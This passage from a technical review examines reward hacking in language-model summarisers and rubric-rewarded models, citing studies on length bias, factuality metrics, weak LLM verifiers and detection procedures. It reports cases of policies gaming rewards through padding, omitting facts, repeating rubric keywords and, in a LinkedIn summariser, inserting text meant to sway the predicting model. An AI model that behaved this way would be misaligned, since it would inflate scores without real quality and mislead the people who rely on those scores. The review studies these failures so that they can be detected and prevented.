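Dividing Roit and colleagues' formula by 1 − α gives penalty weights of 0.11 and 0.25 relative to the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues used 0.03, so their penalty was roughly four to eight times weaker if the two rewards were on similar scales. With α at 0.2, Roit and colleagues' 220-million-parameter policy learned to write summaries half as long as the references, while average length barely changed for their policies with 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues' policy also had 770 million parameters, so its small size alone is unlikely to explain why its summaries shrank.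 The weaker penalty is a more likely explanation, although their reward models were also smaller.

Omission was unusually beneficial on XSum because of the references used to train the initial SFT model. Each reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article, which the dataset removes from the source text, so it often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article. In an example from Eisenstein and colleagues, the article calls a man an "ex-Reading defender" and the reference calls him a former Premier League footballer. Raters found only 23.6% of the references fully supported by the source text. An SFT model trained on them learns to add names and numbers that the article doesn't contain, and deleting those improves the summary. On TL;DR, where the classifier already accepted 94.1% of the SFT model's summaries, training on the same reward raised this to 99.4% and shortened the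 summaries by only about one token.

When summaries contain fewer numbers, the count doesn't show whether they lost invented figures or true ones. The raters' questions, by contrast, could miss omissions. The conciseness guidelines penalised surplus detail but not missing detail, and the salience question covered only the main idea, so a summary could pass both without a secondary fact that readers would want. For example, the nine-word summary of the puppy post covers only one of six key facts, but it would pass on attribution and conciseness, and perhaps on salience.

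Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training with α at 0.2, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail. One summary, for example, omitted that police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter". In another 13, the policy had made a detail vaguer, for example by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. Many of these changes may have removed real errors, since the classifier had labelled the earlier version unsupported.

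The human ratings are good evidence that moderate training on entailment improved a model that invented details. They don't show how much true information the summaries lost, and no readers rated the shorter summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. To settle the question, raters would need to list the key facts in each article and check which ones the summaries still include at each stage of training.

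### Do readers want longer summaries?

Extra length in TL;DR summaries is similarly ambiguous, since it may contain useful facts or padding. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons:

log-odds that labellers prefer A to B = θ_A − θ_B + γ log(length of A / length of B)

θ_A and θ_B measure the quality of the two policies apart from length, and γ measures how strongly labellers favoured longer summaries. Setting the last term to zero predicts the preference for summaries of equal length. This accounted for about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's advantage over the SFT model of the same size. Labellers would still have preferred its summaries to the references about 65% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on length.

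The remaining third may not be exploitation. On CNN/DM, the same policy's summaries averaged only 175 characters, and an extra 100 characters went with an overall rating 0.87 points higher on the seven-point scale. For the references, which averaged 314 characters, the increase was only 0.14 points. Labellers may have valued the extra information in very short summaries and cared less about it once a summary covered the main points, which would explain the difference. But this is only a correlation, and articles that suit longer summaries may also be easier to summarise.

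Evidence from other tasks is more troubling. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied open-ended question answering (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange, and dialogue (RLCD), but not summarisation. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, once with a learned reward and once with a reward based only on length:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

This reward is highest when an answer has exactly the target length L, which ranged from 120 to 250 tokens depending on the task. A panel of commercial language models, acting as simulated annotators, compared each policy's answers with the SFT model's. The table gives each policy's win rate, with its average answer length in tokens in brackets.

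| Task | SFT length | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of 8 SFT answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 59 | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, even though it contained no information about the question. A developer therefore couldn't conclude from the 58% for WebGPT alone that the reward model had learned what makes a good answer.

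A judge's preference for long answers does not fully explain these results. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text than training on the length-only reward, but those answers won much less often. The KL penalty may have helped the length-only policy, which did worse without it on both tasks. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. If so, some of the extra length was useful.

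They also compared rewards among answers of similar length, grouped into 20-token ranges. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average reward by 0.82, but by only 0.02 within these groups, so about 98% of the gain came from writing longer answers. The share was 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few SFT answers were as long as the policy's. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the WebGPT share fell to 85%.

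The WebGPT training labels favoured the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the imbalance in the labels by discarding some pairs in which the longer answer had won. On Stack Exchange, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the new reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed.

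*ODIN* (2024) describes verbosity as the most common form of reward hacking in practice and proposes a different remedy. Its reward model has two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and reinforcement learning uses only the quality output. The resulting policies achieved better quality for a given length than earlier methods did. For a summariser, such a method would have to keep rewarding the coverage of another important fact, which usually takes extra words, without rewarding length itself.

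### Comparing summaries of equal length

A length-controlled comparison estimates which of two systems people would prefer if both wrote equally long texts. In this invented example, readers compare summaries of 1,000 posts by policies A and B:

| Length of A's summary relative to B's | Posts | Readers prefer A | Win rate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| Equal | 300 | 150 | 50% |
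| Two-thirds as long | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

Policy A wins 60% of the time overall but only 50% when the summaries are the same length. Its whole advantage comes from writing the longer summary more often. The regression used by Stiennon and colleagues gives the same result, with θ_A − θ_B equal to 0 and γ about 2.1.

The result does not show whether A's extra words were worth reading. If A's longer summaries cover five key facts and B's cover four, readers may have had a good reason to prefer A's, and length control hides a real improvement in coverage. If both cover the same facts, A's extra words are probably padding, and readers are rewarding summaries for looking thorough. Counting key facts as well as measuring the length-controlled win rate can separate these cases. If a product sets a word limit, the length-controlled win rate is more useful than the raw one,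 because A cannot use its extra words.

The best-known automatic evaluation that controls for length is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024), for chat models. An LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and a logistic regression predicts the judge's choices from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that controlling for length raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge favoured longer answers more than users did, at least in chat.

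The method needs some short and some long outputs from every model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this condition, and that its estimates can be poor when a model doesn't meet it. Suppose A's summaries in the example were always 1.5 times as long as B's and won 70% of the time. Either A is better at every length and readers don't care about length, or the policies are equally good and readers prefer longer summaries, and the data would fit both explanations equally well. Comparisons involving other policies could supply a value for γ, but only if readers value A's extra words as much as those of the other policies.

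Strongly optimised summarisers may often fail this condition. If training doubles the length of a policy's summaries, few of them will be as short as the SFT model's, so the regression has to extrapolate to shorter lengths. For chat models that fail the condition, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting for shorter or longer answers to supply the missing lengths. A developer could likewise prompt a summariser for shorter summaries, though this tests whether the policy can write a good short summary, not whether it does so by default.

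### Factuality metrics as rewards

Controlling for length does not correct a metric that gives high scores to empty statements. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that score whether a source supports a summary. They replaced whole summaries with the unfinished phrase "the document discusses". On a scale from 0 to 1, four of the metrics scored the phrase more than 0.2 points higher than the summaries it replaced. Adding such phrases to the end of a summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting its factual errors.

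Most of the metrics also scored an inaccurate summary much higher after the researchers added random sentences from the source, even though the error remained. A metric that averages sentence scores is especially vulnerable. If an unsupported sentence scores 0.2, adding a copied sentence that scores 1 raises the average to 0.6. An entailment classifier that judges the whole summary at once should still reject it for the original error. Rewards for factuality can therefore encourage either omission or copying, depending on how they combine the evidence. Ramprasad and Wallace trained no summariser, so their results show that a policy could exploit these weaknesses but don't show one doing so.

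The sixth metric, a prompted GPT-4o-mini, was much less susceptible to empty phrases. The researchers found a different weakness when they gave it Wikipedia articles from the ConflictBank dataset that had been altered to contain false claims. In about 3% of cases, it gave a higher score to a summary that was true in reality but unsupported by the article, compared with 0.2% for unaltered articles. For a summariser of fiction or recent news, such a reward could favour the judge's prior knowledge over the content of the source.

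If different metrics make different errors, requiring them to agree should remove some of the errors. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) tested this on XSum and TL;DR in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. For each source text, a model wrote two similar summaries. One metric scored them by similarity to the source and another by entailment. The team discarded the roughly 27% to 37% of pairs on which the metrics disagreed and trained the model on the rest with DPO.

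They evaluated the results with AlignScore, a factuality metric not used in training, and asked ChatGPT to compare 500 summaries with the starting model's for overall quality. The table shows the results for two of the four models.

| Dataset and model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | ChatGPT prefers the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4% |
| XSum, LLaMA | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0% |
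| TL;DR, BART | 84.9 | 94.2 | 47.2% |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | 91.4 | 93.5 | 43.4% |

AlignScore rose in every case, including for the two models not shown, but ChatGPT preferred the trained model only once. With 500 comparisons, the two results for BART are too close to 50% to show a preference, while those for LLaMA are clearly below it. Combining metrics helped with factuality. Training LLaMA on the entailment metric alone lowered its XSum score from 86.1 to 84.3 in one setting, while using both metrics and discarding cases where they disagreed raised it to 87.1.

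Training on human preferences lowered the models' AlignScores on TL;DR, by 11.8 points for BART, yet ChatGPT preferred their summaries to those of models trained for factuality about 60% of the time. When Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT for its reasons, the summaries it preferred turned out to contain what they call excessive details, while the factuality-trained models avoided mistakes by leaving details out.

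This may be a real loss of coverage, or ChatGPT may give higher scores for detail that readers don't need. AlignScore is also imperfect evidence of better factuality, because it is one of the four metrics that gave high scores to "the document discusses". Requiring two metrics to agree only protects against errors that they don't share. Neither metric measures whether a summary contains the important facts, so both can give a higher score to a summary that leaves one out.

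## When a language model or a rubric supplies the reward

Developers increasingly use an LLM judge to supply the training reward instead of training a reward model on people's choices. The judge compares two outputs or checks one against a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports suggesting that the makers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 use rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing data. Part of the appeal is that people can read and edit a rubric, unlike the weights of a reward model.

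A typical rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that an output meets:

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Training usually uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the policy generates several outputs for each prompt and is updated to make those with above-average rewards more likely.

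This reward can fail because the judge marks criteria wrongly, or because the rubric omits something readers care about. The best-controlled studies of both problems concern answers to medical and science questions, not summaries. The judge should make similar marking errors on summaries, because it still has to decide whether a text contains a stated fact. Accuracy should be easier to judge in a summary, because the judge can check it against the source, whereas for a medical answer it has to rely on what it learned in training.

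Gaps in the medical rubrics matter for summarisation only if the summary rubric shares them. A rubric that lists a source's key facts resembles the medical ones, but an accuracy checklist can have the opposite gap. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gives instructions for writing a checklist that tests whether a summary agrees with a conversation, including that "leaving information out is fine". A policy trained on such a checklist could pass by writing very little, much like the XSum summarisers trained on entailment.

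Summarisation also involves a trade-off between coverage and brevity. In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), prioritising conciseness instead of completeness raised the SummLLaMA model's conciseness score from 3.66 to 3.86 but lowered its completeness score from 3.43 to 2.40.

Shan and Shao describe policies that repeat a rubric's keywords, for example by writing "I have ensured safety" without doing anything to ensure it. The only check for this in a summariser comes from *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), which rewarded summaries for matching the topics of their sources. Two of the researchers read 200 summaries and found none that overused topic words. The reward also penalised length, which may have helped prevent this.

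### Credit that stronger judges refuse

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two problems by training with one judge, which they call the verifier, and evaluating with others. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted criteria. In each domain, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

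A panel of three newer models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers against the same criteria but was not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were cases where it gave credit and the panel did not.

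During training, the weak verifier's reward rose steeply while the panel's reward levelled off. To find out how much of the rise was false credit, the team compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts. For each criterion, let N be 1 if the verifier credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let J be 1 if all three panel judges reject it. Then

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

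Suppose a policy's new summary of the puppy post gets credit for two criteria that its previous summary did not. The first, with a weight of 3, is for mentioning Friday's inspection, and the panel agrees that the summary does. The second, with a weight of 5, requires both the damage and the threatened deposit, but the summary mentions only the damage. If all three panel judges reject the second credit, the exploitation rate is 5/8, or 62.5%.

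With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medical runs with the weak verifier, the rate for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

J requires a unanimous rejection, so the rate leaves out credits that only one or two panel judges reject. The rate is a share of new credits, so it can rise either because false credits increase or because genuine improvements run out. If the verifier alternates between granting and withholding credit for a criterion, the credit counts as new each time it returns. The rewards themselves are therefore a useful check. The table shows the medical runs, including scores on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with criteria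 written by physicians.

| Training step | Weak verifier: panel reward | Weak verifier: HealthBench | Strong verifier: HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak verifier lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200. It still outperformed the starting model by both measures, so this is reward hacking only in the broader sense. The declines are small, and the team trained each configuration only once.

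The verifiers differed much less when the team measured their agreement with medical and science experts. On macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight, the strong verifier scored 80 in both domains, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Yet the weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits during training. As with learned reward models, accuracy on ordinary outputs is weak evidence of how a verifier will perform under optimisation. The panel judges scored only 79 to 81, so some of the credits they refused may have been deserved.

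Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and sort all 53,447 false credits, which fell into three categories of similar size. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | Text that the verifier wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Mentions the damage and the threatened deposit | "The puppy damaged the flat." |
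| Implied content treated as stated | 34.6% | Says that the lease forbids pets | "She wants to hide the puppy from the landlord." |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Says that the landlord is inspecting the flat on Friday | "The landlord is involved." |

The proportions of the three kinds of grading error barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both verifiers. The policies therefore gained more credit from the same kinds of error rather than finding new ones to exploit. The most common error was crediting a criterion that was only partly met, even though the grading prompt told the judge to reject a criterion if any part was missing. Splitting compound criteria into single facts would prevent this error, but the other two kinds need a more accurate judge.

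### An accurate judge with an incomplete rubric

A better verifier did not solve the second problem. For the medical run with the strong verifier, the team compared the trained model's answers to 500 prompts with the base model's. When the panel judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the base model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

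| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

By these ratings, the policy ended up worse than the model it started from, which is reward hacking even in the strict sense. The other three runs showed the same pattern. Overall quality fell more with the weak verifier. The science run with the strong verifier came closest to matching its base model, winning 37.6% of comparisons against it.

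No human readers took part, and the judges without a rubric had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This probably increased the preference for the base model, whose answers were much shorter. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also reports that a judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model, and that the trained model's answers scored lower than the untrained model's on appropriateness, measured with physicians' criteria that the training had not used.

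Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% rewards the absence of errors or other unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

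The exact split depends on how one classifies borderline criteria. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), which proposes a reward for precision as a remedy, classifies "correctly states that X" as requiring content, but any criterion that also forbids something as requiring absence.

For example, a rubric for the puppy post could encourage padding if it gave each of the six key facts a weight of 3 and "contains no empty sentences" a weight of 2, because 90% of the weight would then reward inclusion.

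| Summary | Key facts | Empty sentences | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short but incomplete | 4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Padded | 6 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Sound | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |

The rubric correctly gives the sound summary the highest reward. But a policy that starts with short summaries gains 0.20 by writing more, even if it adds padding along with the extra facts. The padding criterion is either met or not, so padding lowers the reward by at most 0.10, and after the first empty sentence, ten more don't lower it further.

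The changes during training fit this account. The share of inclusion criteria met by the answers rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The team also compared answers to the same prompt at eight checkpoints. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims (−0.01). Longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. For absence criteria, the correlation with length was zero.

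Comparing answers to the same prompt controls for prompt difficulty, but not for training time. Length, criteria met and errors all increased during training, so they would be correlated even if the rubric's weights had caused none of the errors. Testing whether the weights caused errors requires retraining with different weights or added penalties, which the team leaves for future work.

Results on HealthBench prompts do not settle the matter either. The trained model's fall in overall quality was smaller there (0.24 points), and HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to absence criteria. But the policy never trained on HealthBench's criteria and the judges did not see them, so that weighting can't explain the smaller fall. The prompts themselves are a more likely reason.

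*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to adding up points across criteria, which lets an answer make up for an inappropriate passage with enough extra content. The trained model's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's, but cutting them by 42% did not make them more appropriate, so length alone was not the problem. Increasing the KL penalty restored appropriateness only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning. The two explanations are compatible, since heavy weights on inclusion do the most damage when points for content can offset everything else.

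A length limit solves only part of the problem. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) imposed one because rubric rewards encourage longer responses. A strict word limit would stop a summariser from tripling its output, but the summariser could still fill its summary with whatever the rubric lists and neglect accuracy. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

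### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalisation gap, which needs only the policy and the rubric. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and let it write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. The policy then scores the same answers twice, once with the rubric in its prompt and once without:

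Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt and rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Δ is negative on average, and −Δ estimates a per-token KL divergence between the policy's output with the rubric and its output without it. If Δ is −0.30, each token of the answer is on average 0.74 times as probable without the rubric as with it. A Δ closer to zero means that the policy already tends to write similar answers without the rubric.

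The gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 in the four main runs. With the weak verifiers, it peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, while the training reward was still rising near the end. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel reward. In medical runs with the weak verifier and three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap was a useful signal for when to stop, although ignoring it would have reduced panel reward only slightly.

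The gap could also narrow because the policy had become worse at following the rubric in its prompt. The team tested this in both runs with weak verifiers and found that answers written with the rubric remained stable in quality. In medicine, the panel gave these answers rewards of 0.75 to 0.83 throughout. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt, about twice the trained policy's highest score without it. Longer answers do not explain the signal either, because length increased most in the runs where the gap stopped narrowing.

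The main limitation is that the gap tracks performance on the rubric, including the rubric's errors. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept improving until the end, yet the panel judges without the rubric preferred the base model. A developer could use the gap to detect a careless judge, but not missing criteria. A reward model trained on preferences also has no list of criteria to put in the prompt, so the method does not apply directly to the older TL;DR pipeline.

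### Changing the rubric at every step

The medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout*, where a gold score peaked near step 240, also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and rubrics from the same collection. The two papers share an author, so the second is more an extension than an independent replication. The experiment trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to benchmark prompts outside the training data. The gold judge cost about 20 times as much per token, too much to use on every training answer.

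For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2%, and the gap between the judges then widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. In science, the gold score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. A gold judge that is always equally strict would lower the whole curve without making it turn downwards, but a judge whose errors depend on the policy's style could cause such a decline, so the researchers also looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes this doubt about the cause by giving the training judge known biases, which then trigger reward hacking.

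The proposed remedy removes a random share f of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on the steps that omit that criterion. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

Suppose one answer is ahead of its group by 3 points on a single criterion, and another is ahead by 1 point on each of three criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers still lead by 1.5 points on average, but the variance of the lead is 2.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second. Randomly removing criteria therefore gives a noisier signal for narrow gains than for broad ones. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

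| 8-billion-parameter policy | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Criteria wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

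Dropout hardly changed the peak score in medicine and raised it by about 2 points in science. Its main effect was to slow the later decline, though the science score still fell by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. A developer who can run a gold judge and stops training at the peak would therefore gain little from dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

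Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes that requirement only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes it 50% of the time, and this variant raised the late gold score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Differences of that size may be chance, because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which the researchers trained twice with half the criteria dropped. Its late gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so only the first run suggests a clear benefit. The gains of 6 to 7 points in science are more convincing. Dropout doesn't add missing criteria, however, and because the gold judge also scores against a rubric, the experiment can't show whether dropout helps with qualities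 that the rubric omits.

### Rewarding a summariser by another model's success

A developer can reward a summariser for how well a second model does its job using the summary, instead of having a judge assess the summary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, did this at LinkedIn. A 1.7-billion-parameter model condensed about 5,000 tokens on each member, including their profile, job searches and applications, into a summary. A larger model then read the summary and a job posting and predicted whether the member would apply.

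One reward was simply 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Another measured confidence:

R = (2y − 1)(log p(yes) − log p(no))

Here y is 1 if the member applied and 0 if not. For a member who applied, increasing p(yes) from 0.90 to 0.99 raises this reward from 2.2 to 4.6, even though the prediction was already correct. A third reward measured how well the larger model ranked five jobs.

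All three rewards rose during training, but the confidence reward produced worse summaries. They concentrated on the member's job-search activity and used little from the other sources. One example assured its reader that "the relevance score for these job types is extremely high", which describes nothing about the member and looks like an attempt to sway the prediction. An LLM judge, whose scores people checked, rated the summaries:

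| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage of sources | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Confidence | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |
| Ranking | 89.0% | 78.7% | 96% |

Coverage hardly differed, even though neglect of sources was the main complaint. Coverage is the percentage of sources that the summary reflects, so a brief mention may be enough for a source to count. The evidence for neglect therefore comes from reading the summaries. The table has no row for the untrained model, so it shows that the confidence reward did worse than the alternatives, but not that quality fell during training.

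Without a length limit, the summaries quickly became so long that the team stopped the run early. Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth but did not end it. A penalty of 0.00001 × (length − 150)² for summaries over 150 tokens kept them around 150. The penalty is only 0.1 points at 250 tokens but 0.9 at 450. The summariser also added lists of jobs the member might like, always in a new paragraph, so the team penalised any output with more than one paragraph.

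With these limits, the method was useful. Summaries from a model rewarded for correct predictions helped LinkedIn's existing system predict members' behaviour better than 750 tokens of the original text did. In a two-week test on live traffic, the new summaries raised job applications by 1.2% compared with handcrafted features. Twenty LinkedIn employees rated summaries of themselves at about 4 out of 5 for content and accuracy.

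Summaries can also serve as memory for an AI agent working through a long task with tools, replacing the older part of its record when that gets too long. *CompactionRL* (2026) rewards these summaries when the agent completes its task, and finds that changing only the summarising model makes a large difference to success. *MaxIM* (2026) points out that such a reward comes late and rarely, so it gives little guidance on which details mattered. *CoMem* (2026) instead rewards a summary if an agent that reads it acts as it would have with the full record, and caps the summary's length.

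In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a reward that does not depend on any task. They hide about half of the older record and have a frozen model reconstruct the hidden text from the rest and the summary. An LLM judge scores how much of the hidden text the reconstruction recovers and how much of the reconstruction is correct. The reward is the sum of the two scores (at most 2) minus λ times the share of the length budget used.

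Without the last term, the summariser could get a higher reward by copying most of the record. Summaries were unnecessarily long with λ at 0.01 and lost useful information with λ at 0.2 or more. The best value tested was 0.1. At that value, a summary that uses its whole budget loses only 0.1 points, but this is enough to favour the shorter of two summaries that preserve nearly the same information.

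The team also trained a version in which the judge scored the summary directly, with the same data and length penalty:

| Summariser | Web research (F1) | Coding tasks solved | Questions about past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.29 | 51% | 0.43 |
| Trained on the judge's score for the summary | 0.41 | 54% | 0.36 |
| Trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 59% | 0.47 |
| None (full record) | 0.52 | 63% | 0.77 |

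The judge's direct score was a useful reward for the agent tasks, but it made the summaries worse records of past conversations. Performance fell from 0.51 to 0.14 on questions that combined several conversations, while it rose from 0.24 to 0.71 on questions about updated facts. The summariser may have learned to keep the latest facts and drop older details. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the judge's score changed during training, so this is a sign of reward hacking but doesn't demonstrate it.

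Reconstruction did better on all three tests, partly because its summaries were longer. In the conversation test, they were 11% of the original length, compared with 6% for the untrained model's, so they had almost twice as much room for the answers.

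## Detection by comparison with judges outside the training

A developer who watches only the reward can't tell whether the summaries are improving or the policy is exploiting the reward. Judges that play no part in the training can help by scoring summaries from several checkpoints. If their scores level off or fall while the reward keeps rising, someone needs to read the summaries to find out why.

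### A procedure for comparing checkpoints

1. Choose the judges, their prompts and the test posts before training starts, and write down how large a fall in quality would count as a problem. Someone who picks a judge after seeing the results can often find one that favours the final policy.
2. Pick judges that share neither labels nor model family with the reward. Rule out relatives of the policy as well, and of any model that wrote its training summaries.
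3. Save checkpoints at regular intervals, starting with the SFT model. Have each one summarise the same held-out posts with the same sampling settings.
4. Ask for separate verdicts on coverage, accuracy, coherence and conciseness before an overall one, so that a gain in coverage can't hide a loss of conciseness.
5. Hide which checkpoint wrote each summary, and show every pair in both orders.
6. Record the length of every summary, and report a length-controlled comparison next to the raw one.
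7. Have people read a random sample from the SFT model, from the checkpoint the judges liked best and from the last one. They should also read the summaries on which the reward and the judges disagree most. These belong in a separate pile, because they are useful for finding faults but not for estimating how common the faults are.

The order in which two summaries are shown can change the result. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, GPT-4.1 compared 100 pairs of news summaries, one from a trained model and one from its untrained base. The trained model won 79 times when its summary came first and 69 times when it came second. Always showing the trained model's summary second would have lowered its win rate by 5 percentage points compared with the average of both orders.

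Judges also differ in how strictly they score, so it is more useful to compare checkpoints under the same judge. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* used an evaluator called FineSurE for the training signal and rescored the summaries with another, G-Eval+, to guard against reward hacking. When the prompt asked for completeness over conciseness, the LLaMA model scored higher on completeness under FineSurE. Nearly every model still scored higher on conciseness under G-Eval+, although training had moved the LLaMA model's scores in the intended direction. That shift is evidence that the training worked, and the remaining imbalance may only mean that G-Eval+ scores completeness more strictly.

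When the same team asked people which of two summaries was more complete, it used only pairs with the same number of sentences. This is an easy way to control for length with human readers, though two three-sentence summaries can still differ a lot in word count.

The next table shows how to read the results. "Judge" means the independent LLM judge, and each entry describes the change since an earlier checkpoint.

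| Reward | Judge | People | Length | What may have gone wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Longer | The judge and the readers both favour length | The extra words add key facts |
| Up | Up | Up | Shorter | The judge and the readers both miss omissions | The policy dropped padding or invented details |
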